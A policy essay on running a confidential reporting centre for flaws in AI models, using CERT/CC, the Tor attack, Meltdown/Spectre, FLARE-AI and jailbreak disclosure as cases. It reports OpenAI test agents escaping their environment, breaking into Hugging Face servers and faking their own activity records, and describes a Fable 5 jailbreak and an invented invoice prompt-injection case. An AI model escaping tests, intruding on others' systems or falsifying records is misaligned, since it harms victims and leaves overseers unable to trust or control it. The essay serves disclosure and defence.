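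A reporting centre can deny protection to a few people without deterring the rest. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for aviation for half a century, and pilots still report their mistakes even though the system doesn't protect hijackers. But an AI centre can't simply exclude "crimes". A pilot who drifts off course has usually committed no crime, while a researcher who tests someone else's system without permission may have. Excluding all crimes would therefore drive away many of the people the centre most needs to hear from.

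The centre should instead list a few serious acts, such as extortion, child sexual abuse, and deliberately using a flaw to injure people or steal from them. If a report shows that the sender did one of these things, the centre will not contest a valid demand for the sender's identity. Unlike NASA, it should not forward such reports on its own initiative unless there is an immediate danger to life, because routine forwarding would require its analysts to judge every reporter as a possible suspect. The list should be at the top of the reporting form, so people read it before typing anything.

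## Detecting lost confidence and restoring it

After the attack on Tor, critics expected CERT/CC to lose reporters, and Bruce Schneier thought it had already lost its credibility. The published figures are not enough to tell whether reporters stopped writing to it.

### Whether reporters left CERT/CC

The natural test of whether CERT/CC lost reporters because of Tor would be to compare the number of reports it received in 2013 with the numbers for 2015 and 2016. No such count has come to light, nor has a survey of researchers or a statement by a reporter who left because of Tor. Katie Moussouris's praise of CERT/CC in 2026 is some evidence of trust, but she was comparing it with the Treasury.

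Older figures show that a yearly total can reveal little. CERT/CC counted 4,129 reported flaws in 2002 and 3,784 in 2003, the year NGSS stopped reporting. Even if NGSS had sent CERT/CC all 49 of its 2002 alerts, they would have been only 1.2% of that year's total. The 2003 drop of 345 was seven times that number, so most of it must have had other causes, and CERT/CC could just as easily have lost NGSS in a year when the total rose. Yet one flaw like the one NGSS found and the Slammer worm exploited may matter more than a hundred ordinary reports.

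The people with most reason to leave after 2014 were also a small group, made up of researchers who work on anonymity tools or who find flaws that a spy agency would like to keep. Suppose a centre receives 1,000 reports a year, 50 of them from such people. If they send 40 fewer and everyone else sends 4% more, the centre still receives 998. Its total barely changes, though it has lost four-fifths of the reports from the group it offended.

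CERT/CC's list of published advisories, called Vulnerability Notes, is a poor substitute for a count of reports because it contains only what CERT/CC chose to write up. Only the newest 25 or so of the list's roughly 250 pages cover the time since December 2016, so the centre seems to publish much less than it used to. But a shortage of staff would produce the same pattern as a shortage of reports.

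Reporters could also take flaws elsewhere. Frost & Sullivan (2016), a consultancy, counted 1,337 flaws that vulnerability-reporting organisations disclosed in 2015, 44% more than in 2014. Almost half came through the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that pays finders. Trend Micro owns the programme and put the consultancy's favourable report on its website. A researcher who took a flaw to the programme in 2015 may have been angry about Tor or just wanted the money.

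### Meltdown and Spectre

CERT/CC learned of serious flaws in most modern processors at the same time as the public, in January 2018. Processors save time by guessing what a program will do next. Two attacks, called Meltdown and Spectre, could use traces of those guesses to read passwords and encryption keys from memory that should have been off limits. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' products, had told Intel about the flaws in June 2017, and the companies involved had agreed to publish on 9 January. According to SecurityWeek, they had to publish on 3 January instead because outsiders noticed that operating system developers were preparing patches for what looked like a processor flaw.

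Intel (2018) told Congress in a letter that CERT/CC first learned of the flaws from that public disclosure. Art Manion, who managed the centre's vulnerability analysis, confirmed that CERT/CC had taken no part in the coordination before then (Manion, 2018, *Written Testimony of Art Manion*).

There are better explanations for the vendors' behaviour than distrust of CERT/CC, although distrust would have led them to act the same way. In a letter to Congress, Intel said it had told only companies that could help protect users. It also kept the flaws from US-CERT and planned to brief governments only shortly before publication. It argued that warning operators of critical infrastructure earlier would not have produced fixes sooner and would have made a leak more likely. It listed CERT/CC's guide among the standards it had followed. The letter doesn't rule out distrust, since a company would hardly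 tell Congress that it distrusted a federally funded centre, but nothing in it suggests that Tor influenced Intel's decision.

CERT/CC's practice of notifying widely gave the vendors an ordinary reason to leave it out. Manion said the centre would have told more vendors and other organisations, and accepted that this made leaks more likely. In 30 years and tens of thousands of cases, he knew of "a few leaks" by organisations it had notified. He was comfortable with that risk, but a few large companies that could already contact each other directly might not have been.

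Manion also reported a worry about fairness that is closer to the Tor affair. Vendors asked which governments they should tell, since governments are both customers and regulators. If Intel had brought in CERT/CC, part of the US Defense Department-sponsored SEI, a customer in another country could reasonably have asked why its own government had to wait. This problem would have existed even if nobody at the SEI had ever attacked Tor.

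The secrecy had drawbacks. One Windows update stopped some computers with AMD processors from starting, and another accidentally let any user of a Windows 7 machine take complete control of it. Manion blamed such failures on the complexity of the flaws and, in some cases, on too little time to prepare. Two congressional committee chairmen then wrote to CERT/CC that giving late notice to companies that must test patches can significantly increase the risk (Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities* (2018)). A coordinator might have notified those companies sooner, but it might also have caused an earlier leak.

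### What a centre can measure

An AI response centre should start collecting data on reporters' confidence on its first day, because it can't reconstruct a baseline after a scandal. Four measures are useful, though each can mislead.

The centre can estimate the share of published flaws that never passed through it, but the result depends heavily on who counts the published flaws. Mertens (2017), in *2017, The Flood of CVEs*, found 7,946 entries in the CVE catalogue for 2014 and 6,480 for 2015, a fall of 18%. Risk Based Security, a company with its own database, counted 14,206 and 14,982, a rise of 5%, according to Becker's Hospital Review. If a centre had handled 400 published flaws in each year, the share that passed through it would have risen from 5.0% to 6.2% measured against CVE, but fallen from 2.8% to 2.7% measured against the other database. Risk Based Security also said that CVE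 lacked 6,659 flaws published in 2016, though the company had a commercial interest in finding gaps.

Published flaws in AI models are scattered across papers, company notices and social media, so they will be even harder to count. The centre would learn more by picking 50 of them at random each year and asking the finders why they did or didn't use the centre. Calculating a percentage would have shown that Intel bypassed CERT/CC in 2017, but not that Intel was worried about leaks.

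The second measure is how many reporters come back. The centre should count reporters rather than reports, because a company with an automated scanner may send hundreds. A low rate of return can be harmless, since many people only ever find one flaw, and students who test models for a thesis go on to other jobs. A centre that deletes contact details after each case to protect privacy can't recognise returning reporters, but it can include an optional question on the form about whether the person has reported before.

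Withdrawn reports are a more direct sign of trouble, especially if the reporter gives a reason. But some people withdraw a report because they have found a mistake in it, and many unhappy reporters stop answering instead of withdrawing. Because of its complaint, NGSS withheld future reports, which a count of withdrawals would have missed. A centre may have no withdrawals because the reporters who would have made them no longer send it reports.

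Time to first reply is the easiest figure to collect and the easiest to manipulate, since the centre can send an automatic receipt within a second. The centre should instead measure the time until someone who has read the report responds to its contents. Even this figure would improve if half the reporters left, because the analysts would have more time for the rest.

The centre should publish all four figures every year, broken down by type of reporter and type of flaw, so that one group's departure is visible. It should merge any group with fewer than ten reporters to avoid identifying individuals. ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial control systems, set a precedent by publishing its first annual coordination report, with figures for 2015 (Chemical Facility Security News (2016)).

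An outside university should also run an anonymous survey of researchers every two years, including people who have never used the centre, and ask whether they found a flaw in a model in the past year and, if so, where they took it.

### The steps of repair

Carnegie Mellon's three-paragraph statement of November 2015 did very little to repair the damage from the Tor attack. OpenAI gave a much fuller account of an incident in July 2026, when AI agents it was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Like the SEI, OpenAI had harmed outsiders during security research and then had to explain itself, though it isn't a coordination centre.

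A centre that has broken faith with its reporters should take seven steps, and can take the first four within days.

1. Stop the activity, even before anyone fully understands it. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff traced suspicious network activity to the agents, but the responders on call advised that they didn't need to stop the test, according to OpenAI's technical report. On 5 July the company took a compromised system offline, and two days later it resumed its cyber tests. The agents broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July.

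2. Preserve the records of who approved the activity, who knew of it and what they did. The centre has to suspend its deletion schedule for these records. If it also holds data about strangers, as the SEI did, it should encrypt that data and delete it after warning them, unless a legal demand already covers it.

3. State what data the centre holds and who else has a copy. OpenAI reported that its agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Carnegie Mellon never published a comparable list of the Tor data.

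4. Warn the people affected. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July, the day it connected its agents with the break-in, and told the public on 21 July. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. If the centre can't identify the victims, it should issue a public notice that lets people work out whether they were exposed.

5. Commission an outside inquiry.

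6. Publish the inquiry's report, including any findings the centre disputes.

7. Change the rule that failed, and put the new one in a contract or statute that outsiders can enforce. OpenAI's report contains a long plan of action, but the company decides whether it has carried the plan out.

### Who investigated OpenAI

OpenAI chose its own investigators. It retained CrowdStrike, a security company, to assist its lawyers, and companies can often keep work done for their lawyers confidential. It also had its Safety and Security Committee oversee its review (OpenAI, 2026). The most independent work came from two staff members of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They took no fee, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 for their analysis.

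*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the investigators' terms with OpenAI in unusual detail. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of them at OpenAI's request. OpenAI also chose the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. It could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the engagement. The investigators could say at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the text didn't mention, and they wrote that it had not.

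The investigators' access improved as the inquiry went on. OpenAI had planned for them to spend two days at its offices, where they received about 280 records of what individual agents had done and thought. When they complained that they couldn't tell how complete the set was, OpenAI invited them back. The first set turned out to cover only about 30% of the agents' activity on the message board they had used to plan the attack. By the third visit the investigators had about 1,300 records, from agents responsible for well over 95% of that activity. They discovered only then that dozens of agents had successfully faked parts of their own records, which they would have missed if the inquiry had ended on schedule.

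Even the final version left much unchecked. The investigators couldn't run the main model involved because OpenAI had restricted access to it, and they had no direct access to the company's systems. They had so much material that they relied on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read most of it. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. METR's own standard for such inquiries is higher. It wants outside experts to lead or review them, run the models and study the training data, The Decoder reported.

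The agreed scope also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation and its planned repairs. The investigators therefore didn't examine why staff let the test continue on 27 June, and the public has only OpenAI's account of that decision. Decisions like this matter most for a coordination centre. An inquiry at the SEI with the same scope could have reconstructed every signal the Tor relays sent without examining who approved the attack or how the FBI heard about it.

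Wijk and his colleagues acknowledged another weakness. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and they knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They said this influenced their judgement when drafting and redacting the report, though they stood by their conclusions. A coalition of American states, which had no such worry, wrote to OpenAI in August demanding transparency, according to The Jerusalem Post.

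OpenAI still did far better than Carnegie Mellon. It published its report 37 days after linking its agents to the break-in and let outsiders publish theirs the same day. Carnegie Mellon has never named an outside investigator for the Tor attack.

An AI response centre should choose its investigator before anything goes wrong, and pay them a fixed fee for several years so that they can write a harsh report without losing the next job. The investigator should set the questions, read emails and contracts, and interview staff without a manager in the room. The centre may remove only reporters' identities, victims' data and details of unfixed flaws from the report, and a retired judge can settle disputes over removals. The investigator should publish within 90 days, even if the centre disagrees with the findings.

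### The Tor Research Safety Board

There was no public inquiry at the SEI, and the most visible reform after the attack came from the people it had harmed. In October 2015, a month before the Tor Project publicly accused Carnegie Mellon, someone signing as Aaron proposed on the Tor developers' mailing list a group to advise researchers on their plans. The Tor Project's *Ethical Tor Research* then offered draft guidelines. The Tor Research Safety Board began to take shape in April 2016, when Dingledine drafted its web page (*add an in-progress tor research safety board page*, 2016).

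Researchers send the Tor Research Safety Board a plan before they start, explaining what they hope to learn, what they will do, whom it could endanger, and why the benefits outweigh the remaining risks. Under the board's guidelines, researchers should use a test network where possible, attack only their own traffic, and collect only data that would be safe to publish. The SEI's project would have failed on all three points. The board keeps plans confidential unless told otherwise, and encourages researchers to publish their assessments later.

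In December 2016 Paul Syverson sent a team of undergraduates the board's answer to their proposal. Three members had reviewed it and largely agreed with each other, and all three found the research potentially interesting. The board doesn't rule out a method just because somebody once abused it. In a case from 2017, researchers wanted to measure how long hidden services last by running hidden service directories, one of the two kinds of relay that the SEI's attack had needed.

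Consulting the board is voluntary, and the board says it can't stop people who don't care about users' safety. But researchers who ignore it risk having their relays removed. Since what the board calls "the CMU incident", the people who decide which relays may join Tor have been quicker to remove suspicious ones, though they are likely to leave a relay alone if they know who runs it and why. Tor's developers noticed the SEI's relays in January 2014 and let them stay. A stricter policy on relays would probably have done more to prevent that attack than a review board the SEI's researchers were free to ignore.

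The board has an obvious interest in Tor's reputation, and Dingledine is one of its 12 listed members. The board responds that most members are professors or other researchers who can judge more neutrally. Outsiders can only partly check this, because the board's list of cases stops in 2017, and five of the nine cases were still private or under review when the list was last updated.

The board also can't tell reporters whether CERT/CC is safe to use, because it has no access to the SEI's records or staff. An AI response centre could give the people at risk more influence by reserving a seat for them on the panel that reviews its host's live experiments. For an experiment on AI agents, a consumer group could choose this member. The member should be able to publish a dissent if the panel approves an experiment they oppose.

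## Handling a report about an AI model from receipt to publication

The risk of reporting a flaw in an AI model depends on who sends the report. A student might lose their account with the developer, while the developer might lose the right to sell the model. An AI response centre has to handle both reports by the same rules, so it needs to know what each sender risks.

### What each kind of reporter risks

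Outside researchers usually need an account with a developer to test its model, and the tests often break the developer's terms of service. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) wrote in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. They cited an article that one of them co-wrote, which is evidence that suspensions happened but not of how often. They added, based on conversations with colleagues, that some researchers might choose less controversial subjects to avoid trouble.

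"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposed that developers protect good-faith researchers from legal action (a legal safe harbour) and from account bans (a technical safe harbour). A developer could let a university or non-profit vouch for researchers, to distinguish them from criminals. This would probably work, but whoever vouches for the accounts would hold a list of names that a court could demand, so a coordination centre shouldn't keep that list.

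The US Justice Department said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. Its definition covers testing for security flaws, which may not include getting a chatbot to write instructions for a bomb. The policy also doesn't stop a company from suing the researcher.

Few AI companies promise not to take legal action against people who report flaws in good faith. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies that make AI products and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws. Of the 48 companies whose policies mentioned AI flaws, 67% offered this promise, known as a safe harbour, compared with 18% of the other 120 with policies. In total, about 54 companies offered one, or a fifth of the sample. Even where a policy exists, it often doesn't cover jailbreaks. Eleven policies mentioned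 them, and only three of those accepted them. Google rejected them partly because a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to fix completely.

Some channels that do accept jailbreaks require reporters to keep them confidential. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager, and Adam Gleave, who runs the testing non-profit FAR.AI, described this problem from experience in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that produce help with biological or chemical weapons, but participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids them to disclose even resolved flaws without its consent. A researcher who reports a jailbreak to one developer may therefore be unable to warn others whose models have the same flaw. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now called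 SpaceXAI, a jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

The 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, whose lead author was also Longpre, argued for treating these problems together. One of its 34 authors summarised it for Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes for flaws. The paper called for standard protections for researchers, with safe harbour as the central measure, along with better infrastructure for reports and coordinated disclosure. The combination makes sense because a researcher protected from lawsuits may still have nowhere to send a flaw that affects five companies, and a centre that can reach all five can't stop any of them from suing.

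Employees risk dismissal, and perhaps a lawsuit for breaking a confidentiality agreement. They are also harder to protect than most outsiders, because even an anonymous report on an internal test may narrow the source to the few people who saw it. The centre should warn them of this risk before it accepts the details, as it should with outside testers of unreleased models.

Developers that report flaws in their own models may invite regulation or give rivals something to use against them. They also create a written record of the models' risks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that such a record could later help people sue the developer for negligence. This legal risk also gives developers a reason not to answer reports from outsiders.

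A business that runs somebody else's model, such as a bank with an AI agent on its help desk, may be liable to its customers if the agent leaks their data. If the business reports the leak, the report could be used in court as an admission. The report is also hard to anonymise, because developers told the FLARE-AI researchers that they need to know the model's version, the product through which people reach it, and the location. Those details may identify the bank.

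### FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is an open-source reporting form that produces a standard report and can send it to several organisations at once. Before designing it, the researchers compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 people from 32 organisations. The 49 included 14 academics and nine people from AI developers, but nobody from a bank, hospital or similar business that mainly uses other companies' models.

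Only three of the 12 systems let reporters stay anonymous: Anthropic's, CERT/CC's and the AI Incident Database's. The forms ranged from seven fields for one of OpenAI's to 53 for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Many researchers didn't know that the forms existed. Only CERT/CC's and Google's asked whether the reporter had already published the flaw or planned to. A centre needs to know this on the first day because the flaw may already be public, leaving no embargo to protect.

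FLARE-AI has six required fields and up to 30 in all. It starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers to the first two determine which questions follow. If the reporter answers yes to the third, the form stops the report and directs them to the proper authorities, since possessing or sending such material can be a crime. Only one of the 12 existing systems gave any guidance on this. An AI response centre should copy the third question, because otherwise illegal images could end up on its servers.

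By default, FLARE-AI doesn't store the report or ask who wrote it. This is good protection against a subpoena to its operators, as long as their server doesn't log visitors' IP addresses. Reporters can download the report and send it themselves, or have the system send it to recipients they choose from dozens of developers, agencies, databases and coordinators. Every recipient then has a copy, which a court can order them to produce.

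Sending a report to more organisations also makes a leak more likely. At the 1% risk per recipient assumed earlier, a report sent to 24 organisations has about a 21% chance of leaking, against 4% for one sent to a centre and three developers. When a reporter names an affected model, the software automatically adds the relevant developers, security teams, coordinators and incident databases to the distribution list. Some of these databases exist to publish what they receive. If the flaw is unfixed, the reporter should take those databases off the list and add them after publication.

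Longpre and colleagues recognise that collecting reports of flaws in one place would attract attackers, which is one reason the system doesn't store them. They have no results yet on whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. Testers filed real flaws through early versions and found confusing terms and missing options, which the team fixed. This testing is a reasonable start, but it can't show whether a frightened employee would use the form.

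### The SEI's AI team

One of FLARE-AI's routes goes to the SEI, whose researchers ran the attack on Tor. The institute set up its AI Security Incident Response Team after deciding in the summer of 2023 that AI needed one, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*. The team handles reports of flaws and attacks and researches them. Carnegie Mellon University's *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team* says the team will cover every sort of AI system, but "most importantly" those in critical infrastructure, including defence and national security.

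The announcement contains no separation rule and no disclosure timetable. It sends reporters to CERT/CC's form, so CERT/CC's policy presumably applies. That policy has a 45-day limit and early access for sponsors, and it also lacks a separation rule.

According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, a report sent through FLARE-AI arrives in VINCE, CERT/CC's case-handling platform. Staff from CERT/CC and the AI team review it and arrange disclosure if they think it is warranted. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the AI team and is one of FLARE-AI's authors, points out that a reporter usually sees the flaw in one product and can't check every other company's products. The SEI can, which is an advantage over writing to a single developer.

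The same article says FLARE-AI and CERT/CC are "positioned to be links" in a reporting chain that includes the government's planned AI clearinghouse. It doesn't say whether reports would be passed along the chain automatically or only with the reporter's consent. The SEI could clarify this in one published sentence, and a researcher who has found something an intelligence agency might want should ask the SEI to do so before submitting a report.

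### How a jailbreak took two models off the market

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with extra safeguards against use for hacking. Three days later, at 5:21 pm Washington time, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those on its own staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company had to switch off both models for every customer to comply. The government's letter gave no details, but Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a way to jailbreak Fable 5.

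The evidence points to Amazon as the source. Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown, source says* (2026) cited an unnamed person who said that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who had warned senior officials that week. Politico reported that Amazon had gone to officials on 11 June, after its researchers used a series of prompts to get restricted information about cyberattacks. Several people familiar with Amazon's concerns gave a similar account in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Amazon would not confirm or deny it, and said only that governments often ask for its advice. According to Engadget's *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, officials gave Anthropic the evidence verbally and didn't name the source.

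It is less clear who started the testing. One of Politico's sources said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, according to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*, but Amazon may have been testing it anyway. This matters because a company answering a question from the White House is in a different position from one reporting a competitor. Amazon and Anthropic both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose members have agreed to share jailbreaks with each other. Neither Reuters nor Axios reported that Amazon had tried that channel first.

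The two sides also disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic said the demonstration it saw had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Katie Moussouris, who saw a copy of Amazon's findings, said the prompts were designed for defensive work. White House adviser David Sacks said the government had acted reluctantly, because Anthropic's chief executive refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Semafor reported that officials also suspected a group linked to China of using the same method. Their evidence is unknown, and Anthropic disputed the suggestion.

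There is a reasonable argument for going straight to the government. If a jailbreak gives criminals a powerful hacking tool, even a week may be too long to wait, and a coordination centre can't order anyone to switch a model off. But a centre could have tested the technique on other companies' models in a day or two and given officials and Anthropic the same written result. That result would have undermined the case for singling out Anthropic's models if the company was right, and given the government better grounds for its order if it was wrong.

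No available evidence shows that the suspension made people report fewer flaws. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse it, but Axios mostly describes fears that developers would remove abilities that defenders need. The well-known security researcher whom Anthropic brought in to assess Amazon's concerns had reason to be more worried about speaking up, because the administration then portrayed the researcher as a "radical Democrat".

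Anthropic later opened a channel for jailbreaks of Fable 5 that help with hacking. It pays nothing, but anyone can use it without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Reporters can also tell other affected developers, and can publish once the timing is agreed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to the pressure of the suspension, since Anthropic's channel for weapons-related jailbreaks is still closed. They may be right, though Anthropic could have had other reasons.

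### An invented case: hidden text in an invoice

This case is invented, including the companies and the figures. A graduate student discovers that hidden text in an invoice can make an AI agent send a payment to the wrong bank account. She has tested this on agents from two developers, Alder and Birch, using fake invoices and her own accounts. Both developers' terms forbid such tests. She reports the flaw to an AI response centre that follows the rules proposed in the earlier sections.

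**Receipt and testing (days 0 to 3).** The student gives her name instead of using the anonymous form because she wants credit. The centre sends her a receipt stating that publication is due on day 45. The receipt must also state when the count begins. CERT/CC's policy counts from the initial report, but its guidance for vendors counts from CERT/CC's first attempt to contact them, which could be days later.

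The centre stores the reporter's name separately from her report. Analysts reproduce the failure, write new hidden text that works as well as hers, and test the other main models. They find that a model from a third developer, Cedar, is also vulnerable. People download this model and run it themselves. The testing takes three days, during which no developer can start on a fix. If a fourth vulnerable model turns up on day 25, the centre tested too few models.

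On day 3, the centre sends the student the names of the three companies, then sends each company a differently worded report about its own model only. CERT/CC will keep a vendor anonymous when it coordinates with others, if the vendor wishes. The centre hides all three companies' identities from one another without being asked, because they compete for the same customers. This prevents them from working on a fix together, so Birch may spend two weeks inventing a filter that Alder already has. The centre can pass on a description of the filter if Alder agrees.

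On day 6 Alder suspends the student's account. The centre may have failed to disguise her report, or Alder's software may have flagged her original tests. The centre can't ask Alder about the account without revealing that she is the reporter, so it asks her what she wants to do. She appeals through the ordinary customer form without mentioning the report, and gets her account back after a week.

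On day 10, a government department that pays a fifth of the centre's budget asks for the report because it uses AI agents to pay suppliers. The director refuses, citing the clause in the department's contract that rules out early notice. Like other operators, the department will get a short warning five days before publication. Until then, it will keep using agents that a thief could fool, which is a drawback of the rule. If the department suddenly switches them off on day 12, someone at the centre has probably leaked details of the report, and the director should check the access log that afternoon.

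On day 20, a federal prosecutor investigating a theft subpoenas every report about payment agents since the start of the year, along with the names of the people who sent them. The subpoena covers 14 reports. The centre's lawyer takes over, and staff preserve the relevant records, including the server log with the student's IP address, which the centre would otherwise have deleted on day 30. The lawyer tells all 14 reporters on day 21 and asks the prosecutor for two weeks so that they can object.

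The lawyer also asks what happened, and the prosecutor explains that a company's agent paid $300,000 to a thief. If the thief used the student's method, the centre has only five business days to publish protective advice. The prosecutor agrees to share the invoice. It contains no hidden text, because the thief had broken into a supplier's email and sent a forged invoice. The deadline does not change, the prosecutor withdraws the subpoena, and the centre goes back to its deletion schedule.

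A different prosecutor might have insisted on the names, and a judge might have agreed. If the student had used the anonymous form, the centre would have had no name or IP address to hand over. The centre still pays legal fees under this procedure, and the prosecutor waits longer for an answer. The procedure has failed if an analyst discusses the case with the prosecutor by phone, or if any of the 14 hears about the subpoena from someone else first.

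By day 30, Alder has blocked the attack on its servers. Cedar has a corrected model but is holding it back, because a sudden release might lead people to look for what it fixes. Birch asks for 30 more days to retrain its model. The official who decides on extensions has not worked on the case. She finds that Birch can have a filter ready by day 57 and that nobody can say when the retraining will finish, so she grants 12 days for the filter and none for the retraining.

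All three developers share one publication date, so people who run Cedar's model must wait 12 more days for a warning they could have used on day 45. The official decides that publishing before Birch has a filter would put more people in danger than waiting would. The added risk of a leak is small. If each developer has a 1% chance of leaking over 45 days, the chance that any of the three leaks in the extra 12 days is about 0.8%. The student gets the official's written reasons the same day and can still publish on her own if she finds them weak. Birch has promised a test version by day 50, and if it doesn't arrive, the centre should start preparing a notice for users who have no filter.

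On day 52, with the student's agreement, the centre sends an early warning to 40 operators of critical systems, including the sponsor's payment office. It tells them to stop their agents from changing bank details without human approval, but doesn't explain the attack. On the same assumption about leaks, 40 organisations over five days add about 4% to the chance of a leak, though they could leak only that something is wrong with payments. Some operators will have to check thousands of invoices by hand. If several ignore the warning, it was probably too vague to persuade them.

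On day 57, the centre publishes a notice that names the three models, explains that hidden text in a document can redirect a payment, and tells users what to change. The notice also gives the reason for the extension and includes any statements from the developers. It omits the exact text used in the attack, so customers can't easily check that the repairs work. It also omits the student's name. She asked for this after the subpoena, so she loses the credit she wanted when she gave her name. If thieves start using the exact wording in one developer's copy within hours, the centre can ask that developer about it.

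On day 90, analysts test all three models again and find that Birch's filter misses hidden text in some languages. The centre publishes the finding as an update, and Birch expands the filter to cover them. The centre then closes the case, sends the student the access log and a note of what each recipient did, and deletes her contact details within a week. It records the case in its yearly figures as 57 days from report to notice, with one extension.
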